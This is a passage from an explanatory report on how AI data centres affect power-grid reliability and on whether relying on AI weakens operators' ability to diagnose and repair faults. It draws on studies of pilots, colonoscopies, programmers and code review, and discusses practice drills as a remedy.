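AI probably accounts for a larger share of the growth in demand than of existing demand. PJM expects its peak demand to rise by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30,000 MW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. For North America as a whole, NERC's ten-year forecast of growth in summer peak demand rose by 69 per cent in a year, from 132,000 MW to 224,000 MW. POWER's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* attributes most of the growth to AI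 data centres and "the digital economy", without separating them. NERC's forecast could easily change again, in either direction, even though it leaves out the more speculative projects.

AI training may also disturb the grid in its own way. Thousands of chips often compute at the same time, then all pause to exchange results, so a site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. NERC has reported such swings from large computing loads but has not reported how much AI contributes to them.

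The fault is old and engineers know how to correct it, which supports the view that AI only extends an existing dependence. The better argument that AI changes the risk is that the rules could come too late. Solar farms kept disconnecting for at least five years after the Blue Cut fire while the industry worked out its rules. The largest loss of data-centre demand in Virginia grew about two and a half times in two years, and mandatory ride-through rules are still at least months away. If data centres keep clustering in the same few places, a grid could reach a dangerous loss before the rules cover enough of them. So far, the events have been near misses that did not cause blackouts.

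### Cutting demand on request

The same equipment could make the grid safer. In 2024, Virginia's data centres accidentally dropped about as much demand as operators in Ohio needed to cut in 2003 to prevent the wider blackout. A grid operator who could request such a cut at the right time and place could use it to relieve an overload or a shortage. It would be the wrong response when the voltage is already too high, as it was in Spain.

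Texas now requires new loads of 75 MW or more to accept cuts when a power shortage forces operators to disconnect customers. Utility Dive reports that NERC lowered its forecast of the demand Texas would have to meet in the summer of 2026 by 3,700 MW, or 4.6 per cent, because operators can now curtail more data centres. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* of August 2026, new large loads that do not bring enough generation of their own would cut their use before other customers. PJM's board also wants to pay them for doing so. By December, six regional grid operators, including PJM, had sent FERC proposals on large loads. The proposals differ on how often a data centre might have to cut back, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

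Savalia argues that staying connected during a dip and cutting demand on request depend on the same equipment and settings, so owners could prepare for both at once. He thinks grid operators will not trust a promise of controlled cuts from an industry that sheds 3,000 MW without warning.

Data centres can sustain such cuts only for a limited time. Batteries cover only the minutes until the generators start, and many of the generators burn diesel. In a blackout lasting several days, data centres would need fuel deliveries at the same time as hospitals and water utilities. A company can pause training an AI model for a day with little harm to anyone else, but it cannot do the same with hospital records or bank payments. Grid operators will need to know which of these a data centre is running before they ask it to cut back.

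## Trials of whether AI use weakens the skill to diagnose and repair

Data centres mainly affect how failures start and spread. AI could also affect how long repairs take, because people who rely on it may lose the skill to find and fix faults themselves, or never learn it. This is called deskilling, and people worried about it long before language models existed.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), pointed out that designers who automate a plant leave people the tasks that were too hard to automate. Operators normally watch the machine work and take over when it can't handle a situation. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than in routine operation, but they have had less practice than people who ran the plant by hand every day.

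Operators need practice both to control a process and to diagnose its faults. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a few years may perform like a novice again, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own poor control. Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people build by trying things and seeing the result, and that they recall best if they use it often. It also requires knowing the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such time.

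Watching the machine is a poor substitute for practice. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so a plant needs automatic alarms. She then asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms failed without its operators noticing.

The first operators of an automated plant have usually run it by hand and bring that skill to the job, but their successors never acquire it. A plant could therefore seem safe for years after automation and become harder to rescue as staff retire, much as states found it harder to change their old benefit systems. Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and did not test it. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) still found examples in fields that depend on technology.

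### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly by hand, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off.

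The pilots' manual control was rusty but mostly intact. During the arrival, pilots flying without either aid missed their assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference too small to mean much.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking tasks. Without the flight computer, they had to track the aircraft's position and work out the next step themselves, which none of them practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

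Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, yet 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had another altimeter that worked. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots came close to a stall, and eight set off the stall warning at least four times.

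Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the airspeed fault. Casner and colleagues suggest that skill fades when pilots stop following what the computer is doing, though some pilots may simply be less attentive whatever equipment they use. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, and nobody had tested these 16 earlier in their careers, so it cannot measure how much skill they had lost. The contrast between manual and mental skills is better supported, since it agrees with a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months and kept most of their control skills, but became significantly worse at procedures and at recognising abnormal situations.

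That contrast is a reason to expect AI to weaken repair skills more than older automation did. A language model can suggest why the pressure is falling, while an ordinary controller only opens a valve, so AI could take away practice at the kind of skill that seems to fade fastest. When crews restored Ukraine's power, they had to operate breakers by hand, and someone also had to decide which breakers to close.

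### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some hospitals use AI during colonoscopies to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

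The share of patients in whom doctors detected an adenoma without AI fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. But nobody assigned patients at random. If doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, their results without it would have fallen even if their skill had not changed. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed.

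A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

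The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of experience by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

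Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once people stop using AI. That would help less on a power grid than in a hospital. An operator whose AI assistant suddenly fails has, like the Polish doctors, been using AI until recently, and would need the skill immediately rather than after months without AI.

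### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026), so AI is a more likely cause of the difference they found. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library for running several jobs at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so most were new to the library but not to programming. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

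The group with AI scored 17 per cent lower and did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. According to Engineer's Codex, the gap was largest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The programmers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand it, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Dealing with errors is practice at repair, so an assistant that prevents errors also removes some of that practice.

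Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Those who repeatedly had it debug their code averaged 24 per cent, and those who handed over the whole task averaged 39 per cent. People who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Those who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 per cent. These averages are weak evidence, because the 26 people with AI were spread across six patterns of use and chose those patterns themselves. Stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

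The trial measured what people learned in about half an hour, so it can't show whether an expert forgets a skill after years of using AI. The assistant was based on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A better model might give clearer explanations, or might leave people even fewer errors to learn from. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, and the finding runs against the company's commercial interest.

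Later studies have broadly found that AI harms learning when it replaces effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help was made cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more, although Wu and colleagues tried to separate starting ability from later change. They also found that judging people by their results with AI overestimates how well they would do without it. A manager who watches an operator diagnose faults well with AI could easily overestimate the operator's unaided skill in the same way.

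AI might even speed up learning for people who use it to add to their practice rather than replace it. After following 10,419 users of a programming contest site, Yao (2026) argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two people can therefore produce the same work with AI while only one gains skill.

In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior developers valued AI as a personal tutor, but most thought it made their learning shallower. Nearly all had stopped asking senior colleagues routine questions about code, though they still asked about business rules and design. Those questions might help preserve unwritten knowledge, provided the juniors understand enough of the code to know what to ask.

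### More code than people can review

A shortage of attention could also reduce understanding, even if nobody's skill declines. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they each completed. By the end of the study, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90 per cent of all changes.

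The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a second person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent of changes by the end.

Suppose that before AI the company made 100 changes in a given period, and reviewers looked at 89 of them and commented on 39. It now makes 310, of which people review about 211 and comment on about 65. Colleagues therefore review more changes than before, but the number that no second person has reviewed has risen ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

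This did not visibly lower quality. The share of changes that the company accepted went from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. They say they cannot rule out harm to quality, since these measures miss many defects. If a fault appears only under unusual conditions, the change that caused it might stay in place for months. Microsoft's defective gateway fix ran for more than three months before it helped cause the November 2026 outage.

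He and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the code. Reviewing code is one way engineers learn about one another's work, so less review plausibly leaves fewer people who know each part. But even before the surge, people approved about half of all changes without comment, so a formal review was never good evidence of understanding. An engineer can also study a program after it fails, perhaps with a model's help, though the repair then takes longer.

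The company was well placed to produce code much faster, because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new programs. In its older programs, AI use raised output by only about 12 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Infrastructure operators have many legacy systems, so they may see a smaller increase in new code.

Evidence from open-source software, which anyone can read and modify, is mixed on whether people review changes less often when AI is involved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects run by AI developers. The share of changes that people reviewed was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use than for others, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the share fell below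 30 per cent. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made together with AI closed without an explicit review.

### From these trials to a control room

None of these trials tested people who run power grids or waterworks, and few studies seem to have done so. Bainbridge's argument applies most easily to these operators, since she was writing mainly about industrial plants. The colonoscopy results are harder to apply because doctors look for the same kind of growth hundreds of times a year, while a grid operator may have to explain a combination of faults that nobody has seen before.

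Utilities also repair things in teams. Casner and colleagues told the copilot in their simulator not to point out problems or suggest solutions, as a real colleague would. A control room can call engineers, neighbouring utilities and equipment suppliers, so one person's lost skill matters less. But if all of them use AI, they may all lose the same skill, which would make a second opinion less useful.

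Operators may also have little practice left for AI to take away. Ordinary automation has run pumps and generators for decades, and an operator who diagnoses one serious fault a year is already out of practice. On this view, AI only extends a dependence that began with the first automatic controllers. But operators also learn from the small faults they deal with every week, and an AI assistant could take over most of those.

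Serious failures are too rare to show which view is right. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change. Fifty operators who each met one serious fault a year would take almost 14 years to supply that many cases. A useful trial would therefore need simulators. Researchers could let half the operators use AI for six months, then give everyone unfamiliar faults to diagnose without it, and compare the results with a similar test at the start.

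### Practice as a remedy

Utilities don't need to wait for such a trial before giving operators practice as a precaution, because it takes fairly little time. Suppose ten operators share 200 faults a year, or 20 each. If an AI assistant diagnoses 95 per cent of them, each operator is left with one fault a year, and probably a hard one. Eleven two-hour drills would bring that up to one case a month and take 22 hours, a little over 1 per cent of a working year. A large utility can spare the time, but a village waterworks with one operator may have nobody to run the drill or cover the shift.

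The content of the drills matters as much as the number. The pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues think airlines may practise only a few familiar failures. A utility that rehearses the same pump fault every spring could be making the same mistake.

Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies and using simulators to present rare faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. A very simple simulator can teach how a plant behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one.

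Bainbridge also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the plant to manual control. Rotating people between jobs can serve a similar purpose, as on the aircraft carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied.

The Polish results are a reason not to rely only on occasional work without AI to maintain skill. The 19 doctors carried out 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after AI arrived, about 34 each, and their detection rate still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Drills with feedback may work better than switching the AI off now and then, because the trainer can tell operators what they missed.

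### Better repairs, if the AI is available

AI could also leave operators more skilled than they are now. Trainees could have a model explain strange readings, give their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and practice on a new set of AI-generated faults in every drill. Small utilities, which rarely have a specialist to teach new staff, would gain the most. The programmers who asked for explanations did well on the quiz, but people in a hurry tend to ask for the answer, so a control-room assistant would have to encourage operators to ask for explanations.

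AI could also shorten repairs without making staff more skilled, by finding the fault itself. If it were always available and usually right, losing the unaided skill would matter little. Suppose a repair takes 10 hours today. With AI it takes 5, but after years of relying on AI, staff need 20 hours without it. The average repair is then shorter than today if AI is available for more than two-thirds of failures.

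That average is misleading if the AI is unavailable during the worst failures, as it could be when power or communications are down. Suppose a utility has nine small failures a year, each affecting 10,000 people for two hours, and one large failure affecting 410,000 people for 22 hours. If AI halves the length of the small outages, but the large one cuts off the AI and lasts twice as long, the yearly loss rises from 9.2 million service-hours to about 18.1 million. Nine out of ten repairs would still be faster, so the utility's staff would have good reason to think the AI was working well.

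A local model with its own power supply would make that outcome less likely, for the same reason that staff should be able to reach recovery keys without the network. Bainbridge raised a similar concern in 1983 that operators used to computer displays might lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel and leave only the detail to the computer. Even a local model can be wrong about an unfamiliar fault, so someone still has to be able to check its diagnosis against those readings. A utility has to test its staff with the AI switched off to find out whether they can do that.
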